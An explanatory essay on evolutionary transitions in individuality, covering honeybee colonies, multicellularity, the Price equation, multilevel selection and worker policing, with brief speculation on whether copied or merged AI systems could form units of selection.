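# Evolutionary transitions in individuality as a model for AI lineages that merge or grow

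## What a transition in individuality is, and why it is asked about AI

A honeybee colony contains one queen, many thousands of workers and, for part of the year, males called drones. The queen lays nearly all the eggs. The workers are also female, but they rarely have offspring and spend their lives gathering food, building comb and defending the nest. The colony itself reproduces by splitting. Once it has grown large enough, the old queen leaves with a swarm of workers to found a nest elsewhere, and a daughter queen takes over the old one. In many other bee species, each female lives alone and raises her own young, as the honeybee's distant ancestors did. At some point, insects that had reproduced on their own became parts of a colony that reproduces as a whole.

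In what biologists call an evolutionary transition in individuality, entities that could once reproduce independently come to reproduce only within a larger and more complex individual (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*). The smaller unit (a cell, an insect) is the part, and the larger one (an organism, a colony) is the whole. A superorganism is a group whose members serve its reproduction or aims even if it means their own death, and the usual example is a honeybee colony. The biology of these transitions rests on a long record of observation and experiment, but its extension to AI systems that people copy, merge or enlarge rests mostly on argument.

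### What natural selection needs

The theory starts from an abstract account of natural selection. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's reasoning to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. A set of things that satisfies all three is a Darwinian population.

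Suppose a dish holds 10,000 bacteria, of which 100 resist a toxin by neutralising it. If the resistant cells double every hour while the number of other cells stays the same, the 100 become 12,800 after seven hours, and their share of the dish rises from 1% to more than half. This increase requires heredity. Without it, the resistant cells would still divide faster, but their daughters would be no more resistant than any other cell, so the advantage would disappear with each generation.

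The three principles are not limited to organisms, and Lewontin held that they apply at every level of biological organisation. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, goes further and applies the same test to genes, groups, species, artifacts and ideas, asking whether they vary, whether they pass on their traits when they reproduce, and whether some reproduce more than others. Something can pass this test without having its own machinery of reproduction. Viruses, for example, evolve even though they multiply only by inducing cells to copy them. Even when something passes the test, the resulting evolution can be trivial.

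### The standard cases

*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) lists the four transitions that appear in almost every account. Genes that had replicated separately joined into chromosomes. Two microbes combined into the eukaryotic cell, the complex type of cell found in animals, plants and fungi. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms. Solitary insects gave rise to eusocial colonies, in which some members reproduce and others work.

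Complex cells began when one microbe took in a bacterium. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) gives a date of between 2.2 and 1.5 billion years ago. The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. They have lost most of their genes to the cell's nucleus and cannot live alone, but they still divide on a schedule partly separate from the cell's. Multicellular life arose several times, probably when a cell divided and its daughters stayed attached. Many of these lineages developed little further, and Godfrey-Smith notes that their descendants survive, if at all, as thin filaments in the sea.

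The framework that joins these events comes from the 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Their own list was longer. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives its eight entries as replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, the division of labour between DNA and protein, the complex cell, sex, multicellular life, colonies and human societies. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry defined the transitions mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. They added that units that could replicate independently before a transition could replicate afterwards only as parts of a larger unit.

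The two descriptions pick out different events. Language changed how people pass on information, but people still had children of their own. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, critics therefore objected that the original list lacked theoretical unity, and later work has concentrated on how smaller individuals come to nest inside larger ones. Transitions in individuality are this narrower class, though sources differ somewhat on which events belong to it. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) names only the complex cell, multicellularity and eusociality as canonical, whereas *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) keeps the origin of societies on the list.

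In all four standard cases, the parts lose independent reproduction and the whole gains it. Neither change is absolute. Cells in a human body still vary, divide and pass on their traits, so they still meet the conditions for natural selection. But a skin cell that outgrows its neighbours contributes nothing to the next human generation, because only eggs and sperm do that. Godfrey-Smith calls such cells partly "de-Darwinized". Koonin likewise describes selection on the parts as suppressed but not eliminated, with cancer as the result when control over cell division fails. Workers in ant, bee and wasp colonies can often still lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, although in some species they police one another to prevent this.

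### Relatives and unlike partners

In *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions* (2000), the biologist David Queller examined how kinship made some of these unions possible. Fraternal transitions join relatives, such as when the cells of one clone form a body or the daughters of one queen form a colony. Egalitarian transitions join unlike partners, such as when two kinds of microbe formed the complex cell.

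Kinship matters because a relative carries many of the same genes. A worker that raises siblings can therefore pass on her genes without laying an egg. Hamilton's rule, which Bourke gives in the form that applies to helpers in a family, states when natural selection favours this:

b × r(siblings) > c × r(offspring)

Here b is the number of extra siblings that survive because of the help, c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and each r is a degree of relatedness. In a clone of cells, both values of r equal 1. In a family with one mother and one father, both equal one half, averaged over brothers and sisters. The two values then cancel, and helping spreads if b is greater than c, as when a worker raises three extra siblings and gives up two offspring. If the siblings have different fathers, r(siblings) falls, and b must be larger relative to c for helping to spread. A division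 of labour in which most members never reproduce can evolve in this way.

Partners of different kinds cannot leave reproduction to each other. Neither microbe in the early complex cell had inherited the other's genes, so each had to keep reproducing inside the combined cell. Their interests aligned only to the extent that they reproduced together.

Whether fraternal or egalitarian transitions are more common depends on how strictly one counts. Koonin considers fraternal transitions relatively easy, since multicellularity and eusociality each evolved several times, but he thinks egalitarian ones are even more common because he includes every symbiosis that benefits both sides. Some small fish called gobies share a burrow with a shrimp, but Godfrey-Smith thinks it is a stretch to say that the pair reproduces, since the fish and the shrimp reproduce separately. If a transition requires the parts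 to lose independent reproduction, many partnerships do not qualify.

### Growing, reproducing and merging

All of this assumes that we can tell a new individual from the growth of an existing one. That is easy for humans and fruit flies but harder for plants, as the biologist Daniel Janzen showed in his 1977 article "What Are Dandelions and Aphids?". Dandelions can set seed without fertilisation, and each of these seeds is a clone of the plant that bore it. A field of such dandelions could be counted as many individuals or as one.

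Janzen answered that the plants in the field are scattered pieces of a single evolutionary individual, which he described as "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots".

A chain of cases in Godfrey-Smith shows why the claim is less odd than it sounds. An oak is one individual with many branches. What look like thousands of trees in a grove of quaking aspen have all grown from one connected root system, and it seems arbitrary to count them separately just because the connection is underground. Strawberries spread by runners, which are thinner and break easily. If an unbroken runner joins two parts of one plant, accidentally snapping it hardly seems enough to create a second individual. A cloned seed is then only one step further, a part that the plant has released from the start.

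Godfrey-Smith nevertheless rejects the conclusion as a general rule. If clones never count as offspring, bacteria do not reproduce when they divide, and a resistant strain that takes over a dish has not undergone natural selection, which is absurd. The cells in a body are also not all genetically identical. Human body cells divide about a trillion times a day, and he cites an estimate by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers that every possible change to a single letter of the genome occurs hundreds of times daily somewhere in the body. A strict rule of one genotype to one individual would therefore count any large organism as many individuals.

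He proposes looking for a fresh start. A dandelion seed begins from one cell, and a small mutation at that stage can alter the whole plant, so he counts the seed as offspring. A strawberry runner begins from a larger piece of tissue, so it is only a partial fresh start. On this view, there is no sharp line between reproduction and growth.

The choice changes how we count individuals. When a field of cloned dandelions goes from 100 plants to 1,000, Janzen sees one individual that has grown tenfold, with no other dandelion in the field to compete against. Godfrey-Smith sees 900 more individuals, and selection can act among them as soon as mutations make them differ.

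Reproduction must also be able to increase the number of individuals. A caterpillar rebuilds much of its body to become a butterfly, but one caterpillar yields at most one butterfly. Godfrey-Smith points out that if individuals can only be replaced one for one, some can do better than others only if the population keeps shrinking.

Merging reduces the number of individuals, but it amounts to a transition in individuality only if the product reproduces as a unit. Two human embryos occasionally fuse in the womb and develop into one baby, whose body is a mixture of two sets of cells. The baby is a single organism but not a new kind of reproducing unit, because its own children will not arise by fusion. Slime moulds come closer to a transition. When food runs short, up to hundreds of thousands of free-living amoebae gather into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and forms a stalk that disperses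 some of the cells as spores. The merger with the swallowed bacterium was a full transition, since the merged cell produced more merged cells.

### From organisms to AI systems

Attempts to extend the theory beyond cells and insects have mostly concerned human societies and remain disputed. Societies have division of labour and members who depend heavily on one another. Nejad Kourki argues that this is not enough, because societies do not typically reproduce as units and so do not form a Darwinian population of their own. Carmel and colleagues describe the field as still largely speculative in their introduction to a collection of papers on the subject. In a paper in that collection, Paul Rainey suggests that humans and some form of AI might together become a higher-level organism, provided that offspring inherit the interactions between humans and AI that affect survival and reproduction.

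A model of the kind behind present-day chatbots consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Weights are data, so a computer can duplicate them exactly. A copy is one running instance of a model, in which a computer has loaded the weights and is using them to do a task. Many copies can run at once from the same weights, each with different instructions and a different record of what it has done so far. Shutting one down leaves the stored weights intact.

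Developers also train existing weights further, which produces a changed model that gets most of its abilities from the earlier one. An AI lineage is a set of AI systems linked by descent, whether through copying, further training or some other modification of an earlier system. Whether the members of such a lineage form a Darwinian population is disputed. Janzen's problem applies to them too, since a thousand copies running from one set of weights could count as a thousand individuals or as one that has grown.

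A replication cap limits how many copies of an AI system may run or exist at once. Such a cap has to define what counts as one copy, and it doesn't by itself limit how large each copy can be. Would it therefore favour large integrated systems over many small separate ones?

If it did, a further question would be whether selection among AI systems would continue. Okasha (2009), in *Units and levels of selection*, observes that during a transition selection can operate on the parts and on the whole at the same time. Natural selection continued after insects formed colonies, because the colonies competed with each other. Large integrated AI systems might likewise become the new units of selection, or they might be so few, or so unlike anything that reproduces, that selection among AI systems would stop.

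## How selection on parts and selection on wholes are told apart

Since selection can act on parts and wholes at once, biologists need to work out how much of a change comes from each. They usually start with an equation that the population geneticist George Price devised in the early 1970s. The equation is a form of accounting, and nobody disputes its arithmetic, but biologists and philosophers disagree about how to apply it to a transition in individuality and about what it would mean for selection on the parts to stop. Their debate is about biology and does not address AI.

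### The Price equation

In some groups, cooperators give up some of their own reproduction to help everyone around them, while defectors take the help and give none. Defectors leave more offspring than cooperators in the same group. But a group with many cooperators may outdo a group with few, perhaps because it is more productive or wins direct confrontations, as *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* points out. Whether cooperation spreads depends on which effect is larger.

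Price's multilevel equation, one of four approaches that Lehtonen compares in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, divides selection into a component between groups and a component within them. If offspring always have the same type as their parent, it reads:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

Here z is an individual's type, 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. Its population average, z̄, is therefore the share of cooperators, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one generation. An individual's fitness, w, is the number of offspring it leaves, and w̄ is the population average. W and Z are the average fitness and type within a single group. Cov is covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. It equals the average product of their deviations from their own averages. E is the average over all groups, weighted by group size.

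Cov(W, Z) is the between-group term. It is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring per member, and it is zero if there is only one group. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) treats this term as the formal definition of group selection. E[Cov(w, z)] is the within-group term, which compares individuals only with members of their own group. It is negative when defectors outreproduce the cooperators in their group.

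Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%. Each cooperator leaves 0.5 + 2p offspring and each defector leaves 1 + 2p, where p is the share of cooperators in its group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and defectors at the start | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Cooperators and defectors among the offspring | 168 and 52 | 18 and 112 |
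| Change in the share of cooperators | 80% to 76.4% | 20% to 13.8% |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups. Yet 186 of the 350 offspring are cooperators, so their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 53.1%. It rises because group A, where most of the cooperators live, has produced far more offspring than group B.

The equation adds a between-group term and a within-group term. Average fitness is 2.2 in group A and 1.3 in group B, each 0.45 from the population average of 1.75. The groups' shares of cooperators are each 0.3 from the average of 0.5, so the between-group term is 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. Within each group, a cooperator leaves 0.5 fewer offspring than a defector. With only two types, the covariance is this difference multiplied by the shares of both types, which is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08 in both groups. The sum of the two terms is 0.055, and dividing it by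 the average fitness of 1.75 gives 0.031, the rise in the share of cooperators from 50% to 53.1%.

Now suppose something makes all members of a group reproduce equally, while each group's total number of offspring stays the same. Everyone in group A leaves 2.2 offspring and everyone in group B leaves 1.3. Cooperators then have 176 offspring in group A and 26 in group B, or 202 out of 350, and their share rises to 57.7%. The between-group term is still 0.135, but the within-group term is now zero. Competition inside the groups had reduced the cooperators' share by more than four percentage points per generation.

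Gardner uses the same equation to show that natural selection can be relied on to improve the fitness of groups only if there is no selection within them, for instance because their members are clones or because something represses competition. Otherwise it may favour traits that make the group worse off. He therefore argues that a group can be a unit of selection as soon as some groups outreproduce others, but that we should expect it to look designed for its own success only once selection within it has more or less disappeared.

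The gain in the example is also temporary. If the two groups keep growing separately under the same rules, the overall share of cooperators rises for three generations, to 57.8%, and then starts to fall. By that point group A makes up about 85% of the population, so little difference between groups remains for selection to act on, while defectors keep gaining inside group A. Cooperators can maintain their share only if new groups that differ from one another keep forming.

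How much selection we attribute to each level depends partly on the method. Contextual analysis, an alternative to the Price equation that Lehtonen also discusses, uses regression to separate the effect of an individual's own type from the effect of its group. In the example, cooperating reduces an individual's offspring by 0.5, and living in a group made up entirely of cooperators adds 2. Contextual analysis attributes 0.18 to the group and −0.125 to the individual, compared with 0.135 and −0.08 in the Price equation. Both pairs add up to 0.055. The figures differ because Price's between-group term includes part of the loss from cooperating, since a group with more cooperators has more members who bear that loss.

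The choice between the Price equation and contextual analysis matters most when group membership has no effect on reproduction. Suppose one type of bacterium always leaves two offspring and another always leaves one, whatever their neighbours do. Groups with more of the faster type will average more offspring per member, so the Price equation finds selection between groups, while contextual analysis finds none. A difficulty for contextual analysis is that it can find a group effect even when every group produces the same total number of offspring.

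### Counting members and counting groups

So far, a group's success has meant the number of offspring its members leave, wherever those offspring live. The share of cooperators would be 53.1% whether Group A's 220 descendants stayed together, split into ten new groups or scattered across the landscape.

In 1988, the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished two ways of measuring a group's fitness. In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), fitness is the number of individuals the group produces. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), it is the number of new groups. Gardner repeats an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha in which one group produces twelve individuals in four groups of three, and another produces twelve in three groups of four. The two are equally fit under MLS1, but the first is fitter under MLS2. The measures can also rank groups in opposite orders. In an example from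 Bourrat's *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023), one group produces eight individuals in two groups and another produces six in three, so the first is fitter under MLS1 and the second is fitter under MLS2.

MLS1 can operate without groups reproducing. *Scaffolding individuality* (Griesemer and Shavit, 2023) gives the example of beetles that gather on leaves to feed, then disperse before they mate. The other beetles on a leaf may affect how many offspring a beetle has, and counting those offspring shows which kinds of beetle are spreading. But the groups do not produce new groups, so they cannot form a Darwinian population.

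A transition in individuality ends with wholes that reproduce as wholes and pass on their differences, so explaining one requires counting how many new wholes each one produces. This count can differ greatly from the number of members. For example, a honeybee colony that raised tens of thousands of workers but never swarmed and produced no drones would leave no descendant colonies.

Griesemer and Shavit treat MLS1 and MLS2 as successive stages rather than rival theories. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), Okasha had already proposed three stages. In the first, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. In the second, the group has a fitness of its own, but it remains proportional to that average. In the third, it is no longer proportional, and a group can do well or badly in ways that can't be inferred from its members' average fitness.

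Gardner thinks a better measure of success would remove the conflict between counting daughter individuals and counting daughter groups. He defines success as the expected genetic contribution to the distant future, which biologists call reproductive value. A group's reproductive value is the sum of its members' values, so both methods must give the same total. A small daughter group with poor prospects then counts for less than a large one with good prospects.

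But this creates a difficulty for groups whose members are of different kinds, such as males and females or queens and workers. Some wasps lay one male and one female egg in a caterpillar, where the two siblings compete for food. To measure selection properly, Gardner compares males with other males and females with other females, and it may then be impossible to combine the results into a single fitness for the pair. The problem disappears when the members of a group are genetically identical, like the cells of a body that grew from a single egg.

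### Does fitness move from the parts to the whole?

The biologist Richard Michod gave the most influential account of what happens between the early and late stages. In a 2003 paper, he and Aurora Nedelcu wrote that during a transition the fitness of the group "becomes decoupled from the fitness of its lower-level components". In *In the Light of Evolution* (2007), Michod described the same process as a transfer of fitness from the old individual to the new one.

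His models start from the fact that an organism has to survive as well as reproduce. In a simple example, a cell's fitness is its survival score multiplied by its reproduction score, and a group's fitness is its members' average survival multiplied by their average reproduction. Two unspecialised cells that score 0.4 on both each have a fitness of 0.16, and so does the pair. If the cells then specialise, so that one scores 1 for survival and 0 for reproduction and the other does the reverse, each cell's fitness falls to zero, because one never reproduces and the other cannot survive alone. But the pair averages 0.5 on both, so its fitness rises to 0.25, which can look as if the group has taken over its cells' fitness.

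Experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* seemed to show the same pattern. Researchers selected groups of cells over many generations. The evolved groups left more offspring groups than their ancestors had, but in one version of the experiment their cells did worse when the researchers tested them as cells.

In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022), Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues argue that this is an artefact of measurement. Katrin Hammerschmidt and Paul Rainey, who had worked on the original experiments, co-wrote the paper. The experimenters measured the success of groups over a full group generation, but for practical reasons they could test cells over only part of the life cycle. A cell that divides slowly but helps its group survive will look unfit over a few days, even if it has more descendants than its rivals after several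 group generations.

There are three ways to measure the fitness of a cell in a group. The first follows the cells inside a single group and ignores the births and deaths of groups. The second estimates how the cells would do if they could not form groups. The third counts every cell in the population while groups grow, die and found new groups. Only the third covers the same events as a count of groups, and Bourrat and colleagues prove that the two counts give the same long-term growth rate.

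The proof uses a model in which groups are sorted into size classes. At each step, some groups grow, some shrink, some die, and some release single cells that start new groups. Under fairly general conditions, the proportion of groups in each size class stabilizes, and the number of groups in every class then grows at the same rate. The total number of cells is the number of groups in each class times the cells per group, summed over all classes, so it must grow at that rate too.

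The earlier example of eight individuals in two groups and six in three shows why. If each parent group was the same size as its daughters, the first began with four members and now has eight in two groups, so both its members and its groups have doubled. The second began with two members and now has six in three groups, so both have tripled. Counting total offspring favoured the first group only because it started larger. For the number of groups to keep growing faster than the number of members, the groups would have to shrink forever. Bourrat and colleagues accept that the fitness of groups and members could genuinely decouple if groups grew or shrank without limit, but they consider this unrealistic for a transition.

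Michod has since refined his position with Deborah Shelton. They compare the group's fitness with counterfactual fitness, the fitness its cells would have if they did not live in a group. Counterfactual fitness can fall while the group's fitness rises. For example, single yeast cells do best when they are round, but in yeast that grows in clusters, longer cells do better because more of them can pack together. Bourrat and colleagues agree that the comparison helps show what the cells have given up. They deny that anything has been transferred, because a group cannot receive the fitness a cell would have had elsewhere. The loss also does not cause the transition, since selection in the clusters would favour long cells even if they also did better on their own.

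The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it matters beyond cells. Michod and Dinah Davison argue that fitness has also been transferred in human cultural evolution, although human groups have no reproductive division of labour. Nejad Kourki observes that they must then say what has the fitness at the higher level, and they assign it to integrated sets of traditions, such as those involved in hunting large game. If no transfer occurs even in cells, evidence of a transfer cannot establish that a transition has taken place.

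Bourrat and colleagues suggest looking instead for groups that escape a trade-off their members could not escape alone. For example, many cyanobacteria both photosynthesise and fix nitrogen from the air, but the enzyme that fixes nitrogen is sensitive to the oxygen that photosynthesis releases. Some single-celled species photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen at night. *Anabaena* grows in filaments in which specialised cells fix nitrogen and exchange it for carbon compounds from their neighbours, so the filament can do both at once.

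Trade-off breaking is less convincing as a general test. Bourrat and colleagues acknowledge that organisms also break trade-offs outside transitions. According to a published review of *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, the case against decoupling is compelling, but trade-off breaking may not work as a replacement, since groups might also evolve useful traits where there was no trade-off to break.

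Researchers disagree about whether the shift from MLS1 to MLS2 is a change in the world or only in how we describe it. Okasha took it to be a real change. He argued that a group's success must depend on its members' properties, but these need not be their fitnesses, so selection on groups and selection on members can be objectively independent. Bourrat replies that this independence again comes from measuring the two in different environments. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Benjamin Kerr treat MLS1 and MLS2 as models that are useful at different points in a transition, without committing to whether they are distinct processes.

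Bourrat's answer lies between these positions. He compares an individual to a compressed image, which discards detail but keeps what the viewer needs. We are justified in treating a body as an individual when following it as a unit saves effort and lets us make predictions we couldn't make by tracking every cell. On this view, calling something an individual does not imply that any process among its parts has stopped.

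### What would have to end

Over the long run, the cells of a successful lineage of animals multiply exactly as fast as the animals do, so the cells have not lost their fitness. This point, from the work of Bourrat and colleagues, removes the argument that selection on parts must end because they have no fitness left to differ in.

Their result does not show that selection on the parts continues, either, because it concerns averages, and their model assumes that the cells are genetically alike and leaves out cheats. In group A of the worked example, the group's fitness and the average fitness of its members are both 2.2, but defectors still outreproduce cooperators by 2.6 to 2.1. The dispute over decoupling therefore does not settle whether some parts are gaining at the expense of others in the same whole.

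Selection on parts has ended when the within-group term is zero. Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019), in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, say that parts "freeze" when their fitness depends entirely on their whole. This is the case of equal reproduction, in which cooperators rose to 57.7%. Frozen parts still reproduce, but none reproduces faster than its neighbours. The within-group term is also zero if the parts have no heritable differences, even if they reproduce unequally.

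Neither condition is guaranteed to last, since a mutation can produce a part that differs from the others and reproduces faster. Koonin points to mobile genetic elements, stretches of DNA that make extra copies of themselves within a genome. Genes joined into genomes billions of years ago, yet all organisms still carry these elements and have evolved ways to control them.

The answer can also depend on the timescale. Over a patient's lifetime, faster-growing cell lines in a tumour replace slower ones, and Bourrat and colleagues accept that following cells inside a single body is the right way to study this. Gardner looks across generations instead. Because a tumour normally dies with its host, its cells have no reproductive value, and their spread is not natural selection in his strict sense. He makes an exception for the facial cancer of Tasmanian devils, which spreads between animals through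 bites. Its cells can outlive any particular devil, so he regards the cancer as a separate, parasitic individual.

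## How wholes keep their parts from competing

Selection among parts, measured by the within-group term of the Price equation, requires parts that differ and reproduce at different rates. Bodies and colonies have several ways to make their parts more alike, even out how much those parts reproduce, or keep their differences out of the next generation, but each fails in some circumstances. All the evidence comes from biology, much of it from cells and social insects.

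### Starting from a single cell

Even a blue whale begins as one fertilised egg. A stage like this, at which a new whole starts from one part or very few, is called a bottleneck. It makes the whole's parts begin alike, as AI copies would if they were all reset to the same saved state.

Suppose a tenth of the cells in a simple organism are defectors, which divide faster than their neighbours and do less of the body's work. If the organism reproduces by shedding random fragments of 100 cells, the chance that a fragment contains no defectors is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so almost all its offspring start with some defectors, which then keep spreading within them. If it reproduces through single cells instead, nine-tenths of its offspring start with no defectors and the rest are made entirely of them. These all-defector bodies do badly and leave few descendants. The single-cell bottleneck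 has turned differences within bodies into differences between them, and selection between bodies works against the defectors.

A bottleneck also makes the parts close relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, selection therefore favours helping in a clone of cells, or in a family with one mother and one father, whenever it adds more siblings than the helper loses in offspring. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma concludes that conflict played almost no part in the origin of bodies or colonies. He argues that both arose only in closed groups, where a founding pair stayed together for life and no new genes entered.

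Bourke disagrees about colonies because, besides helping or leaving, a young female insect might mate and replace her mother as queen. In a species where both sexes have two parents, she would then raise offspring instead of siblings, and she is related to both by 0.5. But her mother would get grandchildren (0.25) in place of offspring (0.5), and the other workers would get nieces and nephews (0.25) in place of siblings (0.5), so they all have a reason to resist. In a clone of cells, all these values are 1, so it makes no genetic difference which cell reproduces.

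Bourke's argument requires that workers could once mate and stay in the nest, which Boomsma's closed groups rule out. Bourke notes that bumblebee workers still have the organ in which queens store sperm, and takes this as evidence that workers lost their reproductive abilities gradually. In some species, workers kill the queen in a conflict over who produces the males.

A bottleneck makes the parts genetically alike at first, but mutations accumulate as the body grows. Bourke thinks such mutations were too rare to matter in the earliest multicellular organisms, which had few cells.

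### Reserving reproduction for a few cells

In many animals, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, called the germline, separate from the rest of the body early in development. The other cells can still differ from one another and divide at different rates, but because they don't produce eggs or sperm, the results of their competition last only one lifetime.

Kern Reeve and Robert Jeanne have suggested why a separate germline might evolve as bodies get larger. Mutations gradually make cell lineages less related to one another. A lineage that mutates less stays more closely related to the others than they are to each other. The other cells therefore do better, on average, by leaving reproduction to that lineage than to any other. Bourke calls such a lineage a "virtual dominant" because it can monopolise reproduction without using force.

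Many organisms lack this protection. Plants make flowers from the same growing shoots that make leaves and stems, so a mutation in one branch of an oak can pass into its acorns. Competition can also occur inside the germline. The mutations that cause Apert syndrome, a disorder of the skull and limbs, help sperm-producing cells multiply in the testis, and older fathers are more likely to pass them on.

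### Dividing chromosomes and inheriting mitochondria

The genes in a body can also compete. Most animals and plants have two versions of each chromosome, one from each parent, but put only one into each egg or sperm. Each version normally has an equal chance of being included. Genes can still differ, but a gene usually can't spread by displacing its partner, so it has to help the whole organism reproduce.

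Some genes break the rule that a parent's two copies of a gene are equally likely to be inherited. House mice can carry a group of linked genes called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it. A male with one copy typically passes it to at least 90% of his offspring instead of half. Males with two copies are sterile or die before birth, which limits its spread. Genes elsewhere in the genome share the harm from this distortion but not the benefit, so selection favours any that suppress it. Bourke argues that conflict over such genes was one of several older conflicts that had to be settled before multicellular bodies could evolve without conflict of their own.

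Mitochondria multiply within their host cell. If both parents supplied them, different types would compete in the same cell, and a type that copied itself faster could displace one that provided more energy. Most animals and plants inherit mitochondria only from their mother, which keeps the two parents' types from mixing.

This solution creates a different conflict, because mitochondria in males leave no descendants. Many plants produce both pollen and seeds, but their mitochondria usually pass only through the seeds. In some species, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen. These genes spread if the plant makes more seeds as a result, even though it loses the offspring its pollen would have fathered.

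### Policing in the honeybee

Kinship does much less to prevent competition within honeybee colonies than within bodies. A queen mates with 10 to 20 males, so most of her daughters are half-sisters. The workers cannot mate, but they can still lay eggs that develop into males.

Ratnieks and Visscher explained in 1989 why workers might stop one another from laying eggs. A worker is related to her own sons by 0.5 and to the queen's sons, her brothers, by 0.25. Her relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If n males contribute equally, it averages 0.125 + 0.25/n, which gives 0.375 with one male, 0.25 with two and 0.15 with ten. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so a worker benefits genetically when other workers leave egg-laying to the queen, although she would benefit most from laying eggs herself. Biologists call it policing when members of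 a whole stop other members from reproducing for themselves.

Ratnieks and Visscher tested this by putting male eggs from workers and queens into colonies. After 24 hours, only 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs. The workers could evidently tell the two kinds apart, but they also seemed to destroy more than half of the queen-laid eggs, which would make policing very wasteful.

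Most of that apparent loss probably occurred because the experimenters had moved the eggs with forceps. *Data from: Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* describes a later experiment in which the queen's eggs stayed where she had laid them. Over two days, workers removed 9.6% of her eggs in the cells used to raise males and 4.1% of those in the cells used to raise workers. The queen refilled most of the emptied cells within three days.

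Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, estimated how many eggs workers lay in normal colonies. He used an enzyme that differed between the queens and most of their daughters. The enzyme in a newly laid egg comes from its mother, so it could show that an egg was not the queen's. Visscher also placed 92 worker-laid eggs in two of the colonies and counted how many remained every 15 minutes. The bees removed about 2.6% of the remaining eggs each minute, so half were gone in under half an hour. After correcting for these losses, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of all male eggs, with anything from 4% to 14% consistent with the data, but only about 1 in 1,000 adult males is a worker's son.

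Few worker bees lay eggs. In 17 colonies with a queen, only 0.07% of 10,634 dissected workers had active ovaries, which is equivalent to about 25 bees in a colony of 35,000. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) argue that policing explains this. They reason that other bees will almost certainly eat a worker's eggs, so she can pass on more of her genes by working.

Policing stops most of the differences among workers from affecting who reproduces, but the differences remain, and the effect lasts only while policing continues. If the queen dies and the colony fails to raise another, workers begin to lay eggs and stop destroying one another's. In seven colonies without a queen, 36.4% of workers had active ovaries after a month.

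### Kinship and policing across species

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp to test whether kinship or policing better explains why workers do not reproduce. They measured the effectiveness of policing by how much less likely a worker-laid egg was to survive than a queen-laid egg, so 100% means that no worker-laid eggs survived. The table gives their figures for five of the ten species.

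| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| *Polistes chinensis*, a paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

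Across all ten species, fewer workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective (correlation −0.94). Workers reproduced more where they were more closely related (0.82), the opposite of what would be expected if kinship were the main restraint. In colonies without a queen, where policing does not occur, more closely related workers reproduced less (−0.79).

The sample is small, and nine of the ten species belong to one family, but the main results held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks corrected for shared ancestry. They also checked whether workers in some species were less able to reproduce, using the difference in body length between queens and workers as a proxy. They found no significant link, but a p-value of 0.07 with only ten species does not rule one out. The queenless colonies are better evidence against this explanation, because honeybee workers almost never reproduce when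 a queen is present but did so more than workers of any other species once she was gone.

A larger comparison supports the connection between kinship and policing. *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006) reports that a 2006 study of 90 species found that colonies reared 100 times fewer workers' sons when the queen had mated with several males. It also describes a 2004 comparison of 50 species, by researchers in Lausanne, that found no sign of such a difference.

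Kinship still matters. Wenseleers and Ratnieks think high relatedness was probably necessary for workers to evolve at all. Their evidence concerns what keeps workers from reproducing in present-day colonies.

The biologist Steven Frank had already shown in theory how cooperation can survive when relatedness is low. In a simple version of his model, group members put some of their effort into competing for shares of what the group produces, and the group produces less as a result. An individual's fitness is:

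w = (y/z) × (1 − z)

In this model, y is an individual's competitive effort, z is the group average and 1 − z is what the group produces. A small increase in y brings a direct gain proportional to (1 − z)/z. But relatives tend to compete harder too, which causes a loss proportional to r/z, where r is relatedness within the group. The gain and loss balance when z = 1 − r. Competition therefore takes none of a clonal group's output, but three-quarters of the output of a group with a relatedness of 0.25.

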